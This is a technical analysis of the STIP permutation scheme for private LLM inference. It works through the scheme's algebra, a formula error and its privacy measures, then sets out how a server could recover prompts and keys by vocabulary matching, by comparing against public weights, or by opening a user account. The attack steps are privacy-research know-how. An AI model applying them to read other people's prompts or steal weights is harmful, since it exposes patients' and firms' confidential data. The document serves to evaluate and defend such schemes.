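The hospital does very little computing, but it needs memory to store the embedding table, which takes 903 MiB for LLaMA2-70B. It can't leave the lookup to the server, even if it sends token numbers under a secret renumbering. Each token would always have the same number, so the server could decode the text from the frequencies and patterns of the numbers.

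### Why the shuffles cancel

The server receives these weights for each layer, plus the last matrix W′c:

W′q = πᵀWqπ1, W′k = πᵀWkπ1, W′v = πᵀWvπ2, W′o = π2ᵀWoπ,

W′1 = πᵀW1π3, W′2 = π3ᵀW2π, γ′ = γπ, β′ = βπ,

W′c = πᵀWcπc.

Every matrix begins by undoing the shuffle on its input and ends by applying a new one. For the queries,

Q′ = (xπ)(πᵀWqπ1) = xWqπ1 = Qπ1,

and in the same way K′ = Kπ1 and V′ = Vπ2. The attention scores are then

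Q′K′ᵀ = Qπ1π1ᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ,

exactly as in the original model. Softmax gives the same fractions as before, W′o removes π2 from the values, and the attention output is uπ. Adding xπ gives (u + x)π, and LayerNorm turns this into vπ. The feed-forward block computes

ReLU(vππᵀW1π3)π3ᵀW2π = ReLU(vW1)W2π = zπ,

so the layer's output is yπ, in the order that the next layer expects. After the last layer, yππᵀWcπc = oπc. If F is the original model and F′ the shuffled one, this proves that

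F′(xπ)πcᵀ = F(x).

Suppose a token's embedding has three coordinates, x = (2, 5, 1), and the rows of Wq are (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0). The token's query is

2×(1, 0, 2) + 5×(0, 1, 1) + 1×(3, 1, 0) = (5, 6, 9).

Let π turn (a, b, c) into (c, a, b), as above, and let π1 swap the first two coordinates. The server receives xπ = (1, 2, 5) and a matrix W′q with the rows (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1). It computes

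1×(1, 3, 0) + 2×(0, 1, 2) + 5×(1, 0, 1) = (6, 5, 9),

which is the true query with its first two coordinates swapped. If the key of an earlier token is (2, 1, 3), the server has it as (1, 2, 3). The true score is 5×2 + 6×1 + 9×3 = 43, and the server gets 6×1 + 5×2 + 9×3 = 43.

These equations treat attention as a single block, but real models divide it into heads, each with its own queries, keys and scores. LLaMA2-7B, for example, has 32 heads of 128 coordinates each. If π1 moved even one coordinate from one head to another, the scores would be wrong, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues disguise each head separately. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) also shuffles whole heads, and describes how to do this in models where several query heads share one set of keys.

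LLaMA restricts π1 further because it marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, each pair at a different speed. Yukhimchuk and colleagues show that a disguise generally changes the scores unless it commutes with these rotations. No reordering within a head commutes with them, so if the server runs standard software, π1 can only rearrange whole heads. For LLaMA2-7B, this reduces the number of possible orders per layer from 4,096! to 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. The orders of the values and the feed-forward block are less restricted.

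### An error in the formula for LLaMA

LLaMA's feed-forward block, called SwiGLU, computes two vectors from its input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate:

(xW1 · sigmoid(xW1) · xW3)W2.

For this block, Yuan and colleagues give W′1 = πᵀW1, W′3 = πᵀW3π3 and W′2 = π3ᵀW2π. These weights don't preserve the computation, because π3 shuffles only one of the two vectors that are multiplied element by element. Suppose xW1 · sigmoid(xW1) is (1, 2, 3) and xW3 is (4, 5, 6). The correct product is (4, 10, 18). If π3 turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b), the server multiplies (1, 2, 3) by (6, 4, 5) and gets (6, 8, 15). Undoing the shuffle gives (8, 15, 6).

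The correct formula is W′1 = πᵀW1π3, which Yukhimchuk and colleagues use in their version. The server then multiplies (3, 1, 2) by (6, 4, 5), and undoing the shuffle gives (4, 10, 18). The 2023 preprint had no inner permutations, and its formula was correct. The longer version introduced the error when it added them, and the NDSS paper repeats it.

Yuan and colleagues report identical predictions for LLaMA2, so the software they tested can't have followed the printed formula. The published code doesn't show what they did instead. In the repository *Secure Transformer Inference* (Yuan, 2023), the LLaMA test leaves out both the inner permutations and the position rotations. The GPT-2 example in the NDSS paper also leaves out the inner permutations to keep the code simple.

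### Why STIP doesn't shuffle the order of the tokens

Shuffling the rows of x instead of its columns would put the tokens of the note in a random order. This works for models like BERT, in which every token can draw on every other. It fails for chatbots because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. If the tokens "no", "chest", "pain" arrive as "pain", "no", "chest", the server's standard mask lets "no" draw on "pain", which comes later in the note, and stops "pain" from drawing on the other two.

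If the user sent a mask shuffled to match, the server could work out the correct order, as Yuan and colleagues pointed out in the first preprint. Everyone knows that the original mask allows one token in its first row, two in its second and three in its third. In the shuffled mask the rows allow three, one and two tokens, so the server only has to count them.

Short prompts would be easy to unscramble even without a mask, since three tokens have only six possible orders. Shuffling the tokens also would not protect the weights.

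### What each party sees

| Party | Keys | Parts of the model | Data during inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | π, πc and all inner permutations | All original weights | None |
| Server | None | All weights except the embedding table, shuffled | xπ, Qπ1, Kπ1, Vπ2, the true scores QKᵀ, shuffled hidden states from every layer, oπc |
| User | π and πc | Embedding table | Its own prompt and the full logits |

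The provider could read the prompt if it had xπ, so it must not have access to the connection between the hospital and the server. The hospital could recover much of the model from the shuffled weights, but it never receives them.

The server sees the most, including attention scores that show how strongly each token of the note draws on each earlier one in every head and layer. LLaMA2-7B produces 1,024 tables of these scores per prompt. In Mixtral, a model that sends each token to a few of several specialised blocks, the printed weights also reveal which blocks the model ranks highest for each token. Yukhimchuk and colleagues list other information that survives a rotation: the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them and the repetition of tokens. A permutation is a special kind of rotation or reflection, so it preserves all of these, and it also leaves the individual values intact.

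The shuffled logits also reveal information about the answer. Because πc assigns every token a fixed position, the same position has the highest score whenever "the" is the most likely next token. If the user usually picks the top-scoring token, the server sees the answer with each token replaced by a fixed number. STIP avoids this cryptogram for the prompt by having the user look up the embeddings. The server can collect answers from everyone who shares the same keys and compare how often each number occurs with how often tokens occur in ordinary text.

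The prompt is at risk too, even though the server can't guess π. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Ritual, describes a way to recover prompts directly from shuffled hidden states.

### Why the provider keeps the inner permutations

In the first preprint, π was the only key. Every user had it, so a server that obtained it from one user could unshuffle all the weights. The server could also work out π from a single prompt whose text it knew, by comparing the columns of x and xπ to find where each coordinate went.

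The inner permutations are meant to protect the weights if the server learns π. The server could then turn W′q into Wqπ1, but it still wouldn't know the order of the columns. Yuan and colleagues count (d!)³ᴸ possible keys for a model with L layers, though the restrictions on heads and rotations make the actual number smaller.

But the server can use the model without knowing the original order. The inner permutations still cancel after the server removes π, so the partly unshuffled model gives exactly the same answers as the original. With π, πc and the embedding table, the server has a working copy that it could run for its own customers or fine-tune. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call "model functionality leakage", and address it with enclaves.

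The server can also find π if the original weights are public. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) points out that a server that knows both W and πᵀW can solve for π. The paper considers a single permutation, but the inner permutations don't prevent the attack, because the provider shuffles γ and β with π alone. If the server knows that γ is (0.9, 1.2, 0.7) and receives (0.7, 0.9, 1.2), it can match the values to recover π.

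This matters for the firm in the example, which fine-tuned an open-weight model. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that Yuan and colleagues cite for their own two services, trains small additional matrices and usually leaves γ unchanged. The server could then download the original model, compare the two versions of γ to find π, and use the public embedding table to read every prompt. Even if fine-tuning changed γ slightly, the server could still compare one or more such vectors from every block of every layer.

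### When the server signs up as a user

The server can also get the keys by opening an account. The provider then sends it π, πc and the embedding table, as it would for any customer. The server can reverse π on the prompts of everyone else with the same keys and look up the tokens in the table. It can do the same with prompts it recorded earlier, and it can read the answers with πc. It could also buy the keys from a customer's employee who is willing to sell them.

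Yuan and colleagues treat this as an attack by a malicious server, outside their semi-honest assumption. In practice it differs little from semi-honest behaviour, because the server still performs every computation correctly and no other party can notice anything unusual. To detect the attack, the provider would have to recognise that one of its customers was working for the cloud company.

The defence is to run several copies of the model with different keys and assign users to them at random. The commercial deployment ran ten copies, so one account exposes about a tenth of the users. If every new account gets a random key set, the server needs about 29 accounts on average to collect all ten sets.

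A separate key set for every user would stop the attack on prompts, but each set needs its own copy of the weights. LLaMA2-70B takes up about 140 GB, so the server would need 140 TB for a thousand hospitals. It also couldn't process prompts from different hospitals in one batch, as cloud services do to keep their costs down. The provider can replace the keys from time to time instead. This limits how much one leaked key exposes, but a server with an account would receive the new keys too.

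### Accuracy, speed and distance correlation

Yuan and colleagues tested six families of models, with 4 million to 70 billion weights, on 10,000 samples each, and shuffling never changed the top prediction. The outputs differed slightly because adding numbers in a different order changes how computers round the results.

STIP's speed depends mostly on the network. In a test with 128 prompts, processed one at a time, LLaMA2-7B took about 12 milliseconds per generated token without protection and 30 with STIP over a wired connection. Over a wireless connection with a delay of 250 milliseconds, STIP took 510 milliseconds per token. A 200-token summary would take about 6 seconds over the wired connection and 102 seconds over the wireless one, compared with about nine hours for PUMA. One pass through GPT-2 needed 13.3 MiB of traffic with STIP and more than 90 GiB with CipherGPT.

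The evidence for privacy is weaker. Yuan and colleagues measured distance correlation, a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of numbers appear unrelated. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the distance correlation between the original and shuffled weights averaged 0.062. Multiplying the weights by random numbers instead gave 0.76. For embeddings, shuffling gave 0.14 with 128 coordinates and 0.017 with 8,192. They also cite a theorem that the expected distance correlation for data multiplied by a random matrix and then shuffled is no higher than for data reduced to one random number per token. A low value shows that the numbers no longer line up with their original positions, but it doesn't show that an attacker couldn't put them back.

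The longer preprint also reports a test in which the shuffled GPT-2 was given a prompt without using the keys. The model produced strings of unrelated words, such as "examines Blazers consolation". The stolen weights are therefore unusable as they are, but the test doesn't show how hard it would be to find the keys.

### Three months in commercial use

Yuan and colleagues also used STIP in a commercial chatbot that answers questions about private documents. The chatbot ran a proprietary model with 70 billion weights on rented A100 servers. It processed more than 100 million tokens in three months, taking about 105 milliseconds per token, 12% longer than the unprotected version. This is good evidence that STIP is practical. None of the other software-only designs described so far is nearly this fast with secret weights.

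Yuan and colleagues also report no privacy incidents, but a server that quietly copied the traffic would not have caused any. If a key leaked a year later, the server could read every prompt it had recorded under that key. If the load was spread evenly across the ten key sets and the keys stayed the same, the service processed about 10 million tokens per set, which is plenty for comparing frequencies. A more informative test would give the recorded traffic to independent attackers and measure how much of it they could read.

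### Enclaves and one-time scaling

To stop a server with a user's access from running the model freely, Yuan and colleagues move four small steps into enclaves that run the provider's code, two on the user's machine and two on the server. The user no longer handles π or the embedding table directly, so a server that opens a user account doesn't immediately get them.

1. The user's enclave looks up the embeddings, multiplies each token's row by a new random number and shuffles the columns. If α is the diagonal matrix of these random numbers, the server receives αxπ.
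2. In the first layer, the score between tokens i and j is too large by the factor αᵢαⱼ. The server's enclave divides the factors out, applies the mask and softmax, and scales the result so that the attention output is αuπ.
3. The server's ordinary processors run the rest of the model up to the final LayerNorm. The enclave performs that step and multiplies the rows by α again.
4. The user's enclave receives αoπc and removes both α and πc.

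The scaling does little to protect the prompt. Multiplying a row by a positive number scales its mean and spread by that number, so the first LayerNorm cancels α. After that, the server sees vπ and the later hidden states exactly as it would without the enclave.

The published formulas also don't work for GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, which normalise the input of each block instead of the output. In the middle layers, the normalisation removes the factor α from the input of the feed-forward block, so the block's output z is not scaled by α. The model then adds z to αv, the vector from before the normalisation, which is still scaled. The result is αv + z instead of α(v + z), so the user's enclave can't recover v + z by dividing by α at the end.

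Yuan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn the enclave's transformation from examples. They trained a linear model to predict the enclave's output from the original GPT-2 embeddings of Wikipedia text. With shuffling alone, the error fell quickly. With fixed scaling factors it fell slowly, and with new factors for every query it didn't fall at all. But they didn't test an attacker who divides every vector by its length before training. A scaling factor changes only the length of a token's vector, so this step would leave the shuffling-only problem, which the linear model solved easily.

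They also tried to restore the shuffled model by fine-tuning it. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 31 on the test text. The shuffled version was still above 900 after all its weights were fine-tuned, worse than the 538 of a model trained from scratch on the same data. Adding a trainable layer after the embeddings gave a perplexity above 11,000. Shuffled weights are evidently a poor starting point for training. However, the attacker in this test didn't have the keys, and one who had found π and πc would not need to retrain the model.

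The enclaves added 2.6% to the running time of a small image model and 9.4% to that of LLaMA2-70B. Using them in every layer would have made LLaMA2-70B more than three times slower. The hospital now needs a computer with an enclave, and the provider's code inside it handles the notes in readable form. The hospital therefore has to check that this code sends nothing back to the provider, and both sides have to trust the hardware to keep the enclave's contents secret.

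## How the server can recover the prompt from shuffled hidden states

A server can recover a shuffled prompt without finding the permutation. It guesses the text one token at a time, runs each guess through the model, and checks whether the result contains the same values as the hidden state it received. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) used this method in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* to recover at least 97.6% of their test prompts exactly, even after shuffling both the token order and the coordinates. In their tests, the attacker knew the model's weights. STIP's server has only shuffled weights and no embedding table, so the danger depends on what else the server can find out, and above all on whether the provider started from a public model.

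### Guessing one token at a time

Because of the causal mask, each hidden state in every layer depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, starting with the first. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the prompt has N, there are Vᴺ possible prompts, but the attacker needs at most V × N trials. For example, Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token prompts, but finding the right one takes at most about 6.4 million trials.

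The attacker can cancel the permutation by sorting each vector's values from smallest to largest, because two vectors that contain the same values in different orders then become identical.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with the embeddings "no" = (1, 0, 4), "chest" = (2, 6, 1), "pain" = (3, 1, 6) and "fever" = (0, 7, 2). Instead of using attention, this toy model computes each token's hidden state by adding its embedding to those of all earlier tokens. The prompt "no chest pain" then has the hidden states (1, 0, 4), (3, 6, 5) and (6, 7, 11). If π turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b), the server receives (4, 1, 0), (5, 3, 6) and (11, 6, 7). The table shows the sorted hidden state for every trial, with the matches in bold.

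| Token tried | As the first token | After "no" | After "no chest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | **0, 1, 4** | 0, 2, 8 | 4, 6, 9 |
| chest | 1, 2, 6 | **3, 5, 6** | 5, 6, 12 |
| pain | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 4, 10 | **6, 7, 11** |
| fever | 0, 2, 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 3, 7, 13 |

The server finds the prompt in 12 trials, although there are 64 possible three-token prompts. It also learns π, because comparing (1, 0, 4) with (4, 1, 0) shows where each coordinate went.

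Shuffling the order of the tokens adds little protection, because the server can compare each trial with all the hidden states it received. Only one of these states can come from a single-token prompt. The server finds that state, sets it aside, and looks for the one that results from adding a second token.

The values never match exactly because of rounding differences, so Thomas and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the two sorted vectors and accept a token if the total is below a threshold. This works only if different tokens rarely produce nearly the same sorted values. If ten tokens matched at every step, the number of candidate texts the attacker had to follow would grow tenfold with each step.

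The attacker can speed up the search by using a language model to rank the possible next tokens and trying the most likely ones first. This cuts the average number of trials per token from half the vocabulary to about 100. Keeping a KV cache for the tokens already found made the attack another 15 to 30 times faster.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Thomas and colleagues attacked two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at six layers from layer 1 to layer 26. They used 1,000 passages of educational web text published after the models' training data ended, each cut to at most 50 tokens, and used 50 other passages to set the threshold. The table shows how many prompts they recovered without error, with ranges across the six layers.

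| Model | Hidden states not shuffled | Token order and coordinates shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 99.0–99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7–100% | 97.6–98.9% |

The attack recovered essentially every prompt when only the order of the tokens was shuffled. When only the coordinates were shuffled, as in STIP, it recovered more than 99% of prompts from the earlier layers and slightly fewer from the later ones. It also recovered parts of many of the remaining prompts.

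Most errors occurred because the attack tried likely tokens first. If a prompt contained an odd line break or an accidental repetition such as "the price price", the attack sometimes accepted a likelier token whose values were close enough. Trying the whole vocabulary and taking the best match would avoid this but require more computation. Unusual text, such as a patient number or a password, would therefore slow the attack but not stop it.

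Decoding a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes. In a separate test with 100-token prompts, the average ranged from 49 seconds for a model with one billion weights to about five minutes for Gemma-2-27B. With a better threshold, Gemma-2-27B took 124 seconds, the same as the model with two billion weights. The time depended mainly on vocabulary size and the threshold. Decoding also nearly always succeeded in small-scale tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens. At two minutes per 50 tokens, a 2,000-token medical record would take about 80 minutes.

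### Why a huge number of keys doesn't help

The vocabulary-matching attack doesn't search through the d! possible permutations, so their number doesn't slow it down. Identifying a token in Llama's vocabulary takes about 17 bits of information, and a hidden state with 4,096 values contains far more than that, even when shuffled. Increasing d adds more possible permutations, but it also gives the attacker more values to compare.

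Yuan and colleagues describe a common weakness of permutation schemes, using English words as the example: shuffling keeps the set of values intact. They write that STIP avoids this weakness by shuffling intermediate values instead of the original data. But the values in a hidden state identify a token much more reliably than a word's letters identify the word. *PermLLM* (2024), which describes another design based on shuffling, mentions an attacker who matches sets of values, but assumes that this would take "exponential computation power". That would be true if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once.

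### What STIP's server is missing

Thomas and colleagues tested their attack on shuffled hidden states from open-weight models, not on STIP itself, and argued that the results carry over to STIP, PermLLM and Centaur. *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of their work, presents the attack as one on open-weight models. In one respect, their test was harder than attacking STIP, because they gave each token its own permutation of the coordinates, while STIP uses the same π for every token.

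STIP's server can test a guess without knowing π, because its shuffled model turns a shuffled embedding into the correct shuffled hidden state. But the server needs a shuffled embedding for every token it tries, and only the users have the embedding table. Thomas and colleagues suggest two ways to overcome this.

One method works for models that use the same matrix for input and output, such as Google's Gemma family. In these models, Wc is the transpose of the embedding table. The server holds W′c = πᵀWcπc, and each column is the embedding of one token, shuffled with π. The server therefore has the shuffled embedding of every token in the vocabulary, but doesn't know which token each belongs to. Thomas and colleagues allow for different permutations of the input and output, which they cancel by sorting. Yuan and colleagues use the same π for both, so the server doesn't need to sort.

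For other models, the server can collect embeddings from the requests it receives. LLaMA adds no position information to x, so a token always produces the same row of xπ under the same key. After enough requests, the server has a row for every common token. With GPT-2, which adds position information, the server would have to collect rows separately for each position.

Both methods show the server where the same token recurs but not which token it is, as in a cryptogram. In a model like LLaMA, looking up the embeddings on the user's machine doesn't prevent this, though it was meant to, because the lookup only replaces each token's number with a vector that identifies the token just as well.

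It is unclear how hard this substitution cipher would be to break. Thomas and colleagues expect token frequencies and positions to be enough, since such ciphers are generally easy to break with sufficient text. But LLaMA2 has 32,000 tokens, compared with the 26 symbols in a newspaper cryptogram, and the rare ones, such as drug names, may matter most in a patient's note. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* describes a system that also gives every token a fixed secret number, and reports that several attacks, including one based on frequencies, recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. However, that system hides the embeddings with noise and secret matrices, whereas STIP's server has their exact values. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, STIP's server could also make it generate any amount of text in the same code by feeding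 the column for each chosen token back in.

Thomas and colleagues checked only that no two rows of the embedding table become identical when their entries are sorted, which was true of the Gemma, Llama and Mistral models they examined. They did not test either method from start to finish.

### One user account exposes everyone

A server with one user account has the embedding table, so it doesn't have to solve the cryptogram. It can sort the values within each row of the table and each row of every xπ it receives, then match the rows to read everyone's prompts. Running several copies of the model with different keys doesn't prevent this, because every copy has the same table and a token's sorted values don't depend on the key.

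This conclusion follows from the design, though nobody has published a test of it on STIP. It also means that changing the keys doesn't help, however often the provider does it. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked even though every token had a fresh permutation.

Yuan and colleagues do not treat the embedding table as sensitive. They argue that it is useless without the rest of the model, and cite tiktoken as an "embedding module" that OpenAI has released. But tiktoken is a tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers and contains no embeddings. A provider that published its embedding table for this reason would let the server read all the prompts without having to open an account.

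The random scaling in the enclave version of STIP shouldn't prevent matching either, because the server can remove it by dividing every row by its length. For example, (4, 1, 0) and (12, 3, 0) both become (0.97, 0.24, 0). If a scaling factor might be negative, the server can try both signs. Matching by sorted values then works as before, except that the server can no longer use the row's original length.

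Because the enclave hides the embedding table, the server would still need to learn which values belong to which token. With a user account, it could submit its own text and record the rows that arrive. Each row would give it the sorted values of a known token, up to the scale factor. A few dozen long prompts could cover most of LLaMA2's vocabulary.

The NDSS paper by Yuan and colleagues appeared seven months after Thomas and colleagues presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning, but it does not mention the vocabulary-matching attack, and its security argument still relies on the huge number of possible keys.

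### When the provider starts from a public model

If the provider fine-tuned an open-weight model, the server can download a table of known embeddings and needs no account. The private fine-tuned version differs only partly from its public base, and the reasoning below suggests that this difference often won't be enough to prevent the server from recovering the prompt.

Fine-tuning with LoRA usually leaves the embedding table and the output matrix unchanged. The server could then proceed as follows, before any user has sent a prompt:

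1. It sorts each column of the public Wc and each column of W′c. Matching columns reveal which token each column of W′c stands for, which gives the server πc.
2. It compares the order of the values in a pair of matching columns, which gives it π. If a column contains the same value twice, other columns settle which is which.
3. It uses π and the public embedding table to read the prompts, and πc to read the answers.

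Comparing the public γ with the shuffled γ, as described earlier, reveals only π. Comparing the output matrices also reveals πc, so the server can read both sides of the conversation and run the firm's model itself.

If the provider trained the embeddings too, the match is no longer exact. Let m be the total amount by which training changed the values in one row, and g the smallest difference between that row's original sorted values and those of any other token. Sorting can't increase the difference between two vectors, so the changed row, once sorted, is at most m away from the right token and at least g − m away from every other. The server therefore identifies the token correctly whenever m is less than g/2. Thomas and colleagues checked that g is never zero in the models they examined, but not how large it is. Light fine-tuning would probably leave most tokens recognisable, but after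 heavy retraining the server might recognise too few to recover the prompt.

An attack on a different design supports this. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed ArrowCloak in *Game of Arrows*. It hides a model's weights from a device's owner while leaving most of the computation on an ordinary graphics processor. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the disguised weights and the public model from which the provider fine-tuned the secret one. The attacker first removes a disguise that all the columns share. Because fine-tuning changed the weights little, each column then points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart. The attacker matches the columns to their counterparts to find the secret permutation, then works out how ArrowCloak rescaled each column and reconstructs the secret weights.

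A server that has found π could probably also find STIP's inner permutations. Once it unshuffles the rows, the columns of Wqπ1 are close to those of the public Wq but in a different order. Matching them would reveal π1 and the firm's fine-tuned weights, so starting from a public model puts the firm's secret at risk as well as the hospital's.

### What low distance correlation proves

In symbols, the theorem about distance correlation that Yuan and colleagues cite is

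E[Discorr(x, xAπ)] ≤ E[Discorr(x, xB)].

Here x is a token's vector, A is a random d × d matrix, and B is a random column of d numbers, so xB is a single weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. Yuan and colleagues conclude that recovering the original is infeasible.

But one number can be enough to identify a token. With the weights (1, 2, −1), the four embeddings in the toy example become −3 for "no", 13 for "chest", −1 for "pain" and 12 for "fever", so anyone who knows the embeddings and the weights can match each number to its token. Thomas and colleagues calculated that with 4,096 coordinates and standard normal weights, there is at least a 32% chance that the weighted sums of two vectors differ by 1/64 or more of the total difference between the vectors. They did not test whether this is enough to pick out one token among 128,000 when the values contain rounding errors. But nothing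 in their theorem suggests that it isn't, and STIP's server has thousands of values per token instead of one.

Exact recovery is also possible when correlation is low. If a school gives its pupils random identity numbers, the numbers barely correlate with the alphabetical order of the names, yet anyone with the register can match each number to a name. In the attack, the public model serves as the register. Thomas and colleagues offer a formal proof that distance correlation doesn't measure how well one quantity can be recovered from another, but the proof establishes less than it appears to, because their "reconstructible" quantity always lies so close to zero that guessing zero every time counts as success.

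The theorem also leaves out attention. It covers one token's vector at a time, while the attack uses the way each hidden state depends on earlier tokens. The theorem doesn't cover the first message in STIP either, because the user sends xπ without multiplying x by a random matrix. Its result is an average over random matrices, so it gives no guarantee for a particular model with a particular key.

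The formula that the NDSS paper prints for distance correlation is a different quantity:

1 − (u − ū)·(v − v̄) / (‖u − ū‖ ‖v − v̄‖),

where ū and v̄ are the averages of the two vectors. This is one minus the Pearson correlation, the ordinary measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It equals 0 when the two vectors are identical, so a completely unprotected copy would get the best possible privacy score. Shuffled data would score about 1. Yuan and colleagues measured values close to 0, so they must have used another formula for their measurements, probably the real distance correlation.

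Their finding that larger models leak less also has a simpler explanation. Even unrelated lists of numbers show some distance correlation by chance, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the lists' length. The longest embeddings they tested had 64 times as many coordinates as the shortest, so this effect alone would reduce the shortest embeddings' value of 0.14 by a factor of 8, to about 0.0175. They measured 0.017, which is what one would expect from unrelated lists.

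### Other attacks on intermediate values

Other attacks train a second network to reconstruct the prompt from a model's hidden states or output probabilities. According to Thomas and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this with hidden states from near the last layers of Llama-2-7B and ChatGLM-6B and reached an F1 score of about 60%, which counts both wrong and missing tokens. Morris and colleagues (2023) scored about 75% using only the model's output probabilities, without access to its weights. These attacks are less accurate than vocabulary matching, but they can reconstruct a prompt in one go instead of testing thousands of guesses.

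Distributed inference, where several machines each run a few of the model's layers, exposes hidden states to every machine after the first. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how to reconstruct a prompt from the values that enter layer 37. One test prompt began "A music video was filmed in support of the song", and the attack returned "a. videos is filmed for supports of The song". The meaning is clear despite the grammatical errors, and the rest of the reconstruction included the name of the British film-maker who directed the video.

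An attacker can also target the KV cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents three attacks that reconstruct users' inputs directly from the stored keys and values. A server may keep the cache long after processing the prompt, so someone who breaks in later can still read the earlier conversation. STIP's server stores Kπ1 and Vπ2 for each layer, and it could unshuffle them if it had recovered the inner permutations from a public base model.

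An attacker may not need access to the computer's memory. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports an attack that estimated a hidden state from the electromagnetic signals of a device running a language model, then used a trained network to turn the estimate into text. Across 1,024 prompts, the recovered text had an average similarity to the original of 0.82, where 1 means the same meaning. All the prompts asked the model to say "hello" followed by one other word, so the score mostly shows that the attack recovered the type of request. The estimate was often too imprecise to identify the other word.

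## Attempts to repair shuffling with noise, secret transforms and split prompts

Shuffling fails because it leaves every value of a hidden state intact. Several later designs therefore change the values or give each server only some of them. Adding a little noise to shuffled embeddings stopped the vocabulary-matching attack without measurably reducing quality, but most of that protection would disappear if the server had the permutation. AloePri disguises both the prompt and the weights and has reported good results on a very large model, but the user needs the original weights to set it up. Of these repairs, only adding noise to STIP is meant to keep both the firm's weights and the hospital's notes secret.

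### Adding noise to shuffled embeddings

The hospital's computer adds a separate random number to each coordinate of every embedding, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nobody else needs these numbers, and the hospital can discard them. The server receives the noisy embeddings in shuffled order and computes on them as usual, so the noise passes through every layer and slightly changes the answer.

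Thomas and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 prompts. They measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of one text reappears in the same order in another and equals 1 for identical texts. They measured quality with LiveBench, a test of mathematics, reasoning and language. The table shows the attacker's best result across six layers and the LiveBench score relative to the unmodified model.

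| Change | Recovery, no shuffling | Recovery, coordinates shuffled | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.75 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.83 | 92.2% |

The scores just above 100% are due to chance. With σ = 0.1 the model was useless, but the attacker could still read most of an unshuffled prompt. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the LiveBench score by about 8% and barely hindered the attack.

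A toy example suggests why noise works much better when combined with a shuffle. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (1, 5, 3) and (5, 3, 1.2). Compared coordinate by coordinate, they differ by 4 + 2 + 1.8 = 7.8. Sorted, they become (1, 3, 5) and (1.2, 3, 5), which differ by only 0.2. If noise turns the first state into (1.2, 5, 3), an attacker who knows the order of the coordinates still recognises it easily, but one who sees only the shuffled values has to sort them and picks the second token.

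Thomas and colleagues say the result for σ = 0.01 is necessary for security but not sufficient, because an improved attack might succeed. They sound more pessimistic in the conference version, where they write that their attack "remains effective" against various noise-based defences.

STIP's design suggests one improved attack. The noise changes the prompt but not the weights, so if the firm started from an open-weight model, the server can still find π from the weights and put the coordinates back in order. Only the noise then protects the prompt, and the attack scored 0.93 against noise without shuffling. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because it gave every token its own permutation.

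Repeated tokens also help the server. In a model like LLaMA, the same token always has the same embedding, so a server that groups similar rows can average them to reduce the noise. Averaging 100 copies of a token cuts the noise to a tenth.

The random vector affects the other tokens only through attention, so it doesn't change the embeddings that STIP's user sends at the start. A server with the embedding table could match those directly.

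### Noise without shuffling

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested noise on its own, in many more forms and against stronger attackers. Bell considers a service that stores or transmits a single hidden state, taken from one layer at the last token of a text, and adds Gaussian noise to it. The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. The attacker sees the noisy state and has to pick the right text from 50,000 candidates.

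Bell counted a setting as useful if the model still chose the same next token at least half the time, and as private if the best attacker found the right text at most half the time. None of the 1,536 settings, which covered five models and 32 combinations of model and layer, met both conditions. There were still none when the usefulness threshold was lowered to 20%. At 10%, three settings qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

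How well the noise protected the text depended on what the attacker knew. On Mistral-7B, one method put the noise in directions that distinguish texts from each other but have little effect on the model's predictions. An attacker who compared ordinary distances found the right text 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% under other noise that disturbed the predictions equally. When Bell gave the attacker the shape of the noise, so that it could discount the noisiest directions, its success rate rose to 100%. Bell therefore attributes the apparent protection to the weakness of the first attacker.

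There is also a mathematical limit. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes its strength in every direction, and let F measure how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in each direction. For small noise, the average damage to the predictions is about ½ tr(FΣ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If this may not exceed a budget K, then

max ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d / 2K,

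where Δ ranges over all differences between hidden states with ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ². The left-hand side measures how clearly the most visible difference stands out from the noise.

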